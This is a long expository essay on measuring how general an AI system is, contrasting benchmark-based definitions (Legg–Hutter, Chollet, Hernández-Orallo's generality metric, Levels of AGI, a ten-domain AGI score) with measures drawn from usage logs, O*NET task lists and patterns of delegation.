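# Measuring how general an AI system is by the breadth of tasks people hand to it

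## Two ways of asking how general a system is

The generality of an AI system is the range of tasks it covers. Researchers measure that range either by what the system achieves in tests (a capability-based measure) or by the tasks people give it (a usage-based measure). The two measures can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

Suppose a software company keeps a language model for its own engineers. In tests, the model can do a thousand kinds of task, including drafting a contract, proving a theorem and planning a chemical synthesis, but the engineers give it only ten, nearly all involving code. An older model built into a popular office program fails many of the same tests. Its users include accountants, teachers, landlords and nurses, and together they give it several hundred kinds of task, some of which it does badly. The engineers' model is far more general when measured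 by what it can do, but the office assistant is more general when measured by the range of tasks people give it.

Neither ranking is wrong, because one is based on what a system can do and the other on what people give it to do. People may not give a system tasks it can do because of price, law, habit or not knowing that it can do them. They also give it many tasks it can't do well. If a nurse asks the office AI assistant to work out a shift rota, that counts as a task people give it even if the rota is bad.

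Many studies of AI and work take a fixed list of tasks and check which ones a model can perform. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, instead studied what workers bring to ChatGPT, using message data from its maker, OpenAI. They found that workers were bringing it tasks that historically belonged to other people's jobs. One of their illustrations is a salesperson who used to pass a customer dataset to an analyst and can now explore it alone. Testing the model would not reveal this change, because the change is in who brings the task to the model.

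### Tasks, tests and logs

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as correcting a program or drafting a contract. Deciding where one task ends and another begins is hard. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compared the definitions then proposed for the European Union's AI law and found that all relied on some notion of distinct tasks, functions or purposes. A person would probably say that "recommending" an economic policy and "advising" on one are the same task, but some official lists count them as two. Both kinds of measure have this problem because both involve counting.

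Researchers usually measure ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring method, which lets them compare systems. BIG-bench, a well-known benchmark for language models, contains 213 tasks, including identifying the legal moves in a chess position. To say that a system "can do" a task, someone must also choose a pass mark. Uuk and colleagues point out that a crude autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but would do it poorly. A stricter pass mark makes every system look narrower.

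Measuring generality by use starts with records of what people typed and what the system returned. A conversation is a series of messages between a person and an assistant such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and it may contain one task, several or none. In an agent session, the model also works through a series of steps with tools, opening files, running programs or searching the web, until it finishes the job or someone stops it. The model has more autonomy in these sessions, meaning that it decides and does more without a person directing or checking each step. A single sentence from the user can start an hour of work, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how much the user has delegated.

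People use these models either through an app, where they type into a window, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests straight to the model. An insurer might send thousands of claims letters through an API overnight with nobody reading the individual replies. Providers' records of conversations and agent sessions are called usage logs, or deployment telemetry. A system's breadth of use is the variety of tasks in those logs. Breadth is separate from volume, so an assistant that a million people use to write the same sort of email has heavy but narrow use.

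A published study rarely covers everything in a provider's logs. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues analysed conversations from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's Claude app and left out business customers, including all API traffic. The insurer's letters would not appear in such a sample. The researchers also could not see what happened after the conversation, such as whether a user pasted the code into a working product, checked the answer against another source or took it only as inspiration. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in oversight, because much human checking happens outside the chat window.

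### A shared list of tasks

To count tasks, researchers need a list of them. Most of the usage studies borrow one from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks. The May 2026 release (O*NET, 2026) covers 1,016 occupations. The entries form a hierarchy with four levels.

One of the task statements O*NET lists for computing occupations begins "Modify existing software to correct errors". Its closest match one level up is the detailed work activity "Modify software programs to improve performance". According to Singulariki's *Modify software programs to improve performance*, a page in an unofficial guide to O*NET, this activity belongs to a broader one about designing computer systems, which in turn falls under the very broad heading "Thinking Creatively".

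| Level | Number of entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 18,838 | Modify existing software to correct errors |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Modify software programs to improve performance |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Design computer or information systems or applications |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Thinking Creatively |

At the bottom level, each entry in O*NET's *Task Statements* belongs to exactly one occupation, so two occupations that involve much the same work have separate statements for it. The detailed activities group these similar statements across occupations. For example, the one about modifying software covers 14 tasks from 9 occupations. A statement can fall under more than one detailed activity, so O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file, which links the two levels, has 24,087 links for fewer than 19,000 statements. At the higher levels, each detailed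 activity has one intermediate parent, and each intermediate activity has one generalized parent.

The higher the level, the less informative an entry is. In O*NET's *DWA Reference*, "Thinking Creatively" covers designing control systems for machinery as well as the software repairs. Another of the 41 headings, "Documenting/Recording Information", is broader still. It covers preparing quarterly budget reports, an example from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* also includes recording a patient's weight and documenting a crime scene, and lists 894 occupations under the heading. An assistant that only recorded patients' weights would count under that heading as fully as one that did all three tasks.

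So a claim that people use a system for "hundreds of kinds of task" means little unless we know the level of detail at which tasks were counted. Studies have used different levels. Handa and colleagues matched conversations to task statements, and Chin and Richmond matched each message to a single detailed activity. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, a study of Microsoft's Copilot, chose the intermediate level because it was specific enough to be informative but general enough to apply across occupations. At that level, the ten tasks of the engineers' model might merge into two or three, while the office assistant would have fewer entries than before but still cover a wide range.

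O*NET can serve both measures. An assessor can mark which tasks on its list a model is able to do, and a provider can mark which ones its users request. Uuk and colleagues proposed O*NET as a candidate for the first purpose. Comparing the two sets of marks shows where users don't request a task the model can do, or request one it can't.

The list describes paid work in the United States, so it may miss tasks from other countries and fits private life awkwardly. It also can't include tasks that AI has only just created. The May 2026 release has a separate file of 328 new or revised statements for future data collection, a small number compared with the full list. A match also doesn't show for certain who was asking. Handa and colleagues note that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people who want to eat better.

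### Asking and delegating

Usage logs include both tasks people hand over and questions from people who only want to know something. To separate the two, several studies use a scheme that Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues introduced in 2025 for ChatGPT, which sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. In the version that *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces, asking means seeking information or advice to become better informed or make a decision. Doing means requesting a task for which ChatGPT creates most of the output, such as rewriting an email in a more formal tone or extracting names and dates from a text. Expressing covers messages that do neither, such as talking about a bad day.

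A tenant who wants to know what a letter to a landlord should contain is asking, while one who says "write the letter" is delegating, which is what "doing" means here. Both requests concern the same subject and might fall under the same O*NET category, but the second produces a finished letter, which the tenant may send unread. The classifier labels only the latest message, using earlier ones as context, so a single conversation can move quickly from asking to doing.

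In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, programming, translation and résumé drafting lean strongly towards doing, while health, finance and current affairs lean towards asking. Advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, which gives that person a chance to notice an error, whereas delegated work gets done unless somebody steps in. Asking can still be risky, though. Someone who asks what a newly prescribed medicine does may act on the answer at once without checking it, while a programmer who delegates a function may test it carefully.

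The measured breadth also depends on whether one counts the user's goal or the AI's action. Tomlinson and colleagues classify the two separately, and in 40% of the conversations they studied, the goal and the action had no work activity in common. For example, when someone asks for help with a broken dishwasher, the user's goal is to repair a machine, but the assistant's action is to explain how. Counting goals would extend the system's range to physical work it cannot carry out, while counting actions would record only an explanation, which is routine for the system.

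### Automation and augmentation

Handa and colleagues at Anthropic classify conversations differently, by how much the person stays involved. They define five types and group them under automation or augmentation.

Automation covers the types of conversation in which Claude carries out the task with minimal human involvement. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over the whole task, such as formatting technical documentation, and there is little further exchange. In a *feedback loop*, the user stays involved, but mainly to report what happened when they tried the result. Typically, the user runs a program, pastes the error message into the conversation, receives a correction and runs the program again.

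Augmentation covers the types in which Claude adds to what the person is doing. In *task iteration*, the user and Claude draft something together. For example, the user asks for a marketing strategy, reads the first version and then asks for concrete metrics. In *learning*, the user wants to understand something, such as how neural networks work. In *validation*, the user has already done the work, such as writing a database query, and wants Claude to check the logic.

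Across the five types, the distinction between automation and augmentation does not match the one between delegation and advice. Learning is clearly asking, but task iteration involves a good deal of delegation, since Claude may write every word of the strategy while the user steers. In validation, the user does the work and delegates the checking, which people are supposed to keep for themselves in most discussions of oversight.

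The labels also describe only what happened inside the conversation. A user may heavily rewrite the output of a directive exchange somewhere else, so Handa and colleagues suspect that the true share of augmentation is higher than they measured. Their count could also overstate augmentation, since three rounds of comments on the tone of a contract would count as iteration even if nobody ever looked at the liability clause.

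### Risk and oversight

Suppose a regulator has the staff to examine only one of the two models closely. It could reasonably choose the engineers' model, which has its thousand abilities whether or not anyone has used them. A thief, a reckless employee or next year's customers could start using them without warning. The regulator could also reasonably choose the office assistant, because people already use it for several hundred kinds of task, it does some of them badly, and many of the people relying on it can't tell when it does.

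Which is the better guide to the risk a system poses, the range of tasks it can do or the range of tasks people give it? And which better shows where people need to oversee its work by checking, approving and correcting it, and by being able to stop it? These two questions may have different answers.

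## Definitions based on what a system can do

In definitions based on ability, generality means the range of what a system can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. Many are definitions of intelligence, or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, and include generality as one ingredient. A regulator who chose to examine the engineers' model would have to decide whether being able to do a thousand kinds of coding task is as general as being able to do a hundred tasks spread over law, medicine and cookery. The regulator would also have to decide whether one complete gap, such as an inability to remember anything from yesterday, would outweigh all the model's other abilities. The definitions differ on both questions.

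### Every possible environment

The most ambitious definition leaves no task out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions. An environment is anything that responds to them with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game of chess or a bet on two coins. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter then give the formula:

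Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with K(μ) = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

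Some environments must count more than others, because it is impossible to give infinitely many environments equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

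The definition strongly favours breadth over excellence at a single task. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little in any other, so its total is tiny. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit at least some pattern in a great many environments.

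Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest description in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a workable test. They noted that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computation can approach the true value but nobody can be sure it has reached it. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. That objection matters a good deal to anyone interested in work, because an environment that contains courts, clients and commercial custom takes a very long program to describe. The formula would therefore give drafting a contract almost no weight compared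 with trivial guessing games.

### Ability to learn, or breadth of performance

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system's high scores on a long list of realistic tasks may show little about its general ability, because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill at a given task. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and so can probably learn other things too. The same inference doesn't hold for a chess program, because its designers may have done the learning for it.

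Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over some scope of tasks relative to its starting knowledge and experience, with allowance for how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems with the same starting knowledge reach the same score at sorting invoices, one after a million examples and the other after ten, the second is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet designed his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to make the comparison fair by relying only on a stated set of basic notions close to those people are born with.

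Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to drop intelligence altogether and keep generality. They found that models' results on ARC puzzles were a poor guide to their standing on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, and to their results on practical tests such as extracting names from text. Talk of intelligence, in their view, brings in two assumptions that nobody needs. One is that some fixed set of tasks will always represent ability, and the other is that a single hidden trait produces the results. Their definition of generality is an average:

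E(M) = the expected value of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is model M's performance on task t, scored from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. In their illustration, a robot designed only for handball and badminton fails at polo. An engineer who designs for the whole range of sports gets a robot that can play all three, without needing a theory of "athletic intelligence".

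Chollet could reply that Q contains only tasks somebody has thought of, while the point of a general system is to handle tasks nobody has. Dhar and colleagues would answer that evaluators can add new tasks as they emerge. I don't think either side has to concede, because the two measures have different uses. An office manager who wants to know what a system will do well this month doesn't need to know how it acquired the skill, and Chollet accepts that a plain performance test is right when only the specified task matters. Someone trying to anticipate next year's uses would learn more from how quickly the system learns.

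### Separating generality from ability

Dhar and colleagues acknowledge later in the same paper that an average does not show which tasks a model fails. Of two models with the same mean, one may fail only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. To tell them apart, they use a metric from *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021).

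The metric needs a scale of difficulty. Write ψ(h) for the share of tasks an agent solves at difficulty h. Ability, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call capability, is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second integral gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Both run from zero difficulty upwards. From them come the spread, S, and the generality, Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

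Γ = 1 / S

The subtraction makes the spread zero for an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, because such an agent has the smallest M possible for its ability, exactly Ψ²/2. The more an agent misses easy tasks while solving hard ones, the larger its spread.

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above has an ability of 5 × 1 = 5. Its M is 12.5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 has the same ability, 10 × ½ = 5, but its M is 25 and its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2. Both agents would score 50% on a test with tasks spaced evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10.

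The half-and-half agent might solve number puzzles of any difficulty and no word puzzles at all. A user then couldn't predict from a puzzle's difficulty whether the agent will solve it. The other agent is much easier to predict, because if it can solve one task it can solve every easier one. An agent that fails every task below difficulty 5 and solves every task from 5 to 10 is even less general than the half-and-half agent. It also has an ability of 5, but its spread is about 7.1 and its generality about 0.14. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1 to avoid infinite values. On this scale, the agent with the clean cut-off scores +1, the half-and-half agent scores 0, and the agent that solves only the harder tasks scores −1.

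Generality in this sense doesn't measure how difficult a task an agent can handle. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the idea, compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect only up to difficulty 2. Both are infinitely general, but the first is more capable, so generality and capability have to be reported together.

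Dhar and colleagues' version of the metric does not keep this separation. It measures spread around the average difficulty of the tasks an agent solves, whereas the original measures departure from a clean cut-off. In their version, the agent that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has a generality of about 1.2, and the one that solves every task up to difficulty 5 has only about 0.3, so greater ability makes an agent look less general. Worse, an agent that could solve only tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 would score about 3.5, higher than both. The 2021 formula gives that specialist 0.24, which is surely closer to what people mean by generality.

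When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their formula to real results, they found a mostly weak correlation between ability and generality over 13 comparisons, which included people, chess programs and other software, orangutans and rats. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of the kind they were designed for and missed simple ones that followed another pattern. On a different benchmark, simple learning programs had about the same ability as the human group and were more general.

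The result depends on how difficulty is defined, though. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers using two reasonable definitions of a difficult flower. With one definition, the more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32), and with the other they tended to be very slightly more general (0.11). Choosing a definition is even harder for language models, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for a model. If a model forgot a colleague's name overnight, a scale based on human effort would count that as failing a very easy task, while a scale based on other models' performance would rate the same task among the hardest.

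### Levels of generality

A rougher measure than an integral would satisfy most people who ask how general a system is. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on a grid. The rows show performance relative to adults who have the relevant skill, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The paper defines generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The examples below come from the paper, and the ratings date from 2023.

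| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
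| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

Morris and colleagues assign a general system a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. They rated the chatbots of 2023 "emerging" because, although these wrote short essays at the competent level, they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. This requirement is also their answer to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had argued in 2023 that such models already were AGI because they could discuss almost anything. Morris and colleagues count only tasks done to a standard, though a model that attempts every task and often gets them wrong has breadth of a sort. They count those tasks whether or not anyone has put the system to use.

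The grid has only two columns for generality, although generality varies by degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on it with a scale that has five levels above zero. An agent at the lowest of these has mastered one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to a closely related one. An agent at the next level has mastered a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games. The three remaining levels are for agents that handle a wider range of tasks. A program that writes, tests and repairs software and does nothing else would sit in the grid's narrow column with a chess computer, but it would rank higher than the chess computer on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it covers several related tasks. They want the finer scale because they think forecasts of an agent's impact depend on knowing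 how narrow or general it is.

Neither scale comes with a test. Morris and colleagues deliberately left open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass, beyond saying that the share will be very high and probably below 100%. Google DeepMind, where the grid originated, returned to the problem in May 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The paper argues that the lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to govern well. Its proposed solution starts with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

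### Ten domains of human cognition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. They score an AI out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten domains. They take the domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results.

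| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the test items are easy for people. One asks what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, and another asks the system to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Graders mark the answers by hand and may use whatever tests are best at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed set of questions because developers can train on a fixed set. They also advise rewording questions to catch a system that has seen them before. A drawback of this approach is that two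 graders may reach different totals.

GPT-5's profile is very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with that profile would need constant care. These scores are still in use, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its AI scores from the same table. However, they describe the models of 2025 and don't show how uneven the newest ones are.

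### One factor behind many scores

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a single general factor at its top, which psychologists call *g*, and some researchers have looked for a similar factor in machines. The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on the rest. To test for such a factor in AI, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. If all the correlations are positive, factor analysis finds the single hidden score per model that best accounts for them and shows how much of the variation between models that score explains.

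If one factor explained nearly all the differences between models, the choice of tasks would matter much less, because any decent selection would rank the models in about the same order. Two 2024 studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, give this some support. They found that the capabilities of various AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computing used in their initial training, so the capabilities should also correlate with one another. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 loosely fits this pattern, since seven of the ten domains improved and none got worse.

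Other results fit poorly with the idea that a single factor governs everything. Dhar and colleagues found only a limited connection between leading on ARC puzzles and leading on LMArena, though a single factor should have put the same models ahead in each. Both sets of findings predate the models of late 2026, so whether one factor dominates among those models is an open question.

Even a very strong common factor would not mean that any particular model is general because, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, *g* describes a population. A population with a high *g* can still contain a few extreme specialists. Conversely, when 496 people solved mazes on paper-like grids, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, yet some of the individuals were very general. An AI population is also easy to distort, since anyone can add dozens of near-copies of one odd model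 to the data. The usual rule of thumb is to test at least ten times as many systems as there are tests, so a proper analysis of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains would need about a hundred models.

A worse problem for anyone interested in gaps is that factor analysis can't detect a weakness all the models share, because it works on differences between them. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every other model also scored zero, there would be no variation in that column for the analysis to use. A researcher could then find one powerful factor behind all the remaining scores even though every model failed at memory storage.

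### Who picks the tasks, and how much each one counts

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* traces the domains Hendrycks and colleagues chose to a catalogue of 16 broad human abilities and notes that they left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. They defend the omission by saying that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Morris and colleagues likewise treat physical skill as something that adds to generality but isn't necessary for it.

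*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but weights the domains in nearly the opposite way. It grades each domain 0, ½ or 1. The mean of the cognitive domains makes up half the final score, and a single sensory and motor domain makes up the other half, because cognitive scientists regard the body as central to human thought. A model with no body could therefore never score above 50%, even if it reasoned perfectly. This weighting seems fair for a household robot but would be odd for an assistant that drafts leases.

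Changing the relative weights of the purely mental domains also changes the result. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 66%. If the three memory domains counted double instead, it would fall to 50%. No set of weights would put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 equals or beats it in every domain. The choice of weights therefore affects how far a model seems to be from the human standard, but it can change which model is ahead only if each is better in some domain, such as one at mathematics and the other at memory.

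Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices, and say they chose them to favour breadth. This is a decent defence, because any other weights would need an argument about which abilities matter more, and that depends on what the system is for.

The choice of tasks also depends on which tests are available. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe a leaderboard for AI agents that combines nine benchmarks in web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. They object that these measure specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the underlying qualities of an agent. Software is convenient to test because a computer can check whether a program runs, whereas no such check exists for advice to a grieving family. A benchmark made up of tasks that are easy to mark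 will favour systems that are good at those tasks.

### Whether the weakest area should count most

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weighting for a different reason. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still earns nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces this problem to the use of a plain average, which lets strength in one domain offset failure in another.

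An obvious alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 0%. But if its memory score rose from 0% to 1%, an improvement too small to notice, its geometric mean would jump to about 39%. Such a large change from such a small improvement makes the measure hard to trust, even if the idea behind it is sound.

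Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a total score can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They respond to critics of the average that the total is only a convenience and that evaluators should publish the full profile of scores. They also warn that workarounds can hide a missing ability. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread an entire set of documents every time, which looks like remembering until the work lasts weeks and there is too much to reread.

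Morris and colleagues propose principles that support the opposite view. They judge systems by results rather than process, so a workaround that succeeds counts as a success. An insurer that uses a system to write letters, for example, doesn't mind whether the system remembers a claim or looks it up. They also observe that people count as generally intelligent despite performing unevenly across tasks, so they expect a sensible pass mark to be below 100%. They make an exception for the abilities to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, which they regard as prerequisites for generality. Lacking either would be much more damaging than being bad at music.

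Much of this dispute can be resolved by asking whether a task needs several abilities at once. If someone uses an assistant for spreadsheets and separately for recipes, bad recipes barely affect the spreadsheets, and an average describes that situation quite well. But a month-long project needs planning, writing and memory together, and can fail if any one of them is weak. If a job has five steps and a system gets each right 90% of the time, it will complete the job only about 59% of the time. The weakest ability should therefore count most for work that needs several abilities together, and much less for separate errands.

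The right weights therefore depend on which tasks people need done, and tests of ability don't measure that. Morris and colleagues want benchmarks made of tasks that people value, with testers adding new ones over time, and they lean towards including tests of dangerous skills. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, but their formula leaves Q, the distribution of tasks, unspecified. One way to specify Q is to look at what people ask these systems to do.

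## Definitions based on what people hand over

A usage-based definition takes its list of tasks from people's requests and measures generality by the range of those requests, regardless of how well the system handles them.

The term "general-purpose" often refers to what an AI system can do, even though the word "purpose" suggests what people use it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, so a model that nobody had ever used could still qualify.

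### Purposes, services and tasks

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) start from what they call generality by purpose, meaning that a system is more general-purpose the more diverse its use cases are. They find this idea in the European Union's AI Act and in model cards, the documents in which developers state a model's intended uses.

It is hard to decide what counts as a use case. Suppose a language model translates messages on a social media platform. Its use case could be social media, translation or predicting text. If it is social media, everything people do on the platform counts toward the model's generality. By the same reasoning, ordinary encryption software is more general-purpose than any language model, because far more products contain it. Counting text prediction as the use case would instead give every language model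 exactly one use.

Intended uses can also differ from actual ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that many people have read ChatGPT's documentation, and they warn that people are more likely to use a product for unsuitable tasks when it can be used without instructions.

Another approach weights uses by the money they bring in. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document showed that OpenAI and Microsoft privately regarded a system as general if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions a definition based on $100 billion in profits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that Google's advertising software would then probably count as much more general than language models, although it does only one job.

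They lean towards a simpler definition, in which generality depends on "the number of tasks that external users can ask the system to perform". The word "external" excludes work done only within the organisation. A firm that only runs other companies' payrolls is specialised because it offers clients one service, even though it has its own accountants and sales staff. Microsoft 365, a bundle of connected office services, is general in this sense even without any AI.

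El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest counting the functions in a system's API. This would work for payroll software but not for a chat assistant, which may have a single function that takes and returns text. Users can send thousands of different requests to that function, so anyone measuring an assistant has to count kinds of request instead.

They want a definition like this because they think specialised systems are safer. A developer can test a narrow component separately and give it only the permissions it needs, so a translation model gets no access to the webcam. A general-purpose model needs training data from many sources, which makes private or malicious material harder to find. They acknowledge a counterargument from statistics, Stein's paradox, in which a program that learns from three or more datasets together can make smaller errors overall than separate programs that each learn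 from one. They reply that this argument leaves out the computing required and assumes that nobody has tampered with the data.

But their two safety arguments depend on different kinds of generality. Permissions depend on what users can ask for, so restricting a model to translation helps. The training data problem depends on how the developer built the model. A huge model trained on the whole web but offered only as a translator is specialised by their definition, yet it keeps whatever malicious material got in during training.

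### From requests to full delegation

A chat window accepts any request a user can put into words, so counting the tasks people *can* request makes nearly all modern assistants look equally general. It is more informative to count the tasks people actually request and, separately, the tasks they hand over without reviewing the result.

These counts can differ a good deal even for one person. *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* (Breunig, 2025) describes an expert programmer who avoids using AI to write Rust code or to guide the overall project. The programmer lets it write tests, set up projects, and repeatedly edit and debug code, but checks the results. The programmer lets the AI work unsupervised only when it is reorganising existing tests or writing short scripts. The programmer therefore requests five kinds of work and fully delegates two, but could have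 asked for all seven.

Some definitions of delegation require more than a request. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as transferring the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds responsibility and accountability for the outcome. A usage log can show that someone asked an AI system to write a contract, but not who will be accountable for a mistake in it, so studies based on logs can't apply the stricter definition.

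People may want help with many more tasks than they would hand over completely. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed people about 100 tasks, offering four options from no AI to full automation. The most popular choice was for a person to lead with AI assisting, and no task produced an overall preference for full automation. This was a demanding standard, since each task had about five answers per survey and at least three of five people had to choose full automation. The survey also took place three years before ChatGPT came out, and it recorded what people said they would prefer, not what they did.

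Breunig argues that the tasks experts delegate are a better guide to AI's abilities than benchmarks. Novices may hand over everything, perhaps because they can't check the code or are only making a toy. Experts can check the work, so when they stop checking, they have probably found it good enough, though Breunig admits it's occasionally laziness.

Breunig's comparison with online shopping shows the limits of this evidence. The first secure online purchase took place in 1994, but by 2000 only 22% of Americans had bought anything online. The figure reached 79% in 2016. Breunig attributes the slow growth mostly to social and cultural norms, since the technology was relatively easy. If delegation follows the same course, experts may spend years doing work that AI could already do well. AI can probably do the tasks that experts delegate to it, but the fact that experts keep a task is much weaker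 evidence that AI can't do it.

### What breadth leaves out

Breunig proposes five measures of delegation. One of them, assortment, measures breadth of use. The other four can all rise while breadth stays the same, for example, when people use an assistant only to write emails.

| Measure | What it records | How it could rise without any new kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, or popularity | How many people use the system | Another million people start using it for emails |
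| Frequency, which drives volume | How often they use it | The same people send twice as many emails |
| Share | What part of all their tasks they use it for | People who used it for half their emails use it for all of them |
| Posture, which is close to autonomy | How far they trust it to finish a task alone | People stop reading the emails before sending them |

A system's breadth can also differ from the breadth of each person's use. Suppose a hundred people each give an office assistant two tasks that nobody else gives it. The assistant's breadth is 200 tasks, but each person's is two. Conversely, someone who uses 40 specialised programs for one task each uses AI broadly, even though each program's breadth is only one task. The salesperson in Chin and Richmond's illustration, who can now explore a dataset without an analyst, has broadened their own use, but if analysts were already giving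 ChatGPT that task, its breadth has not changed.

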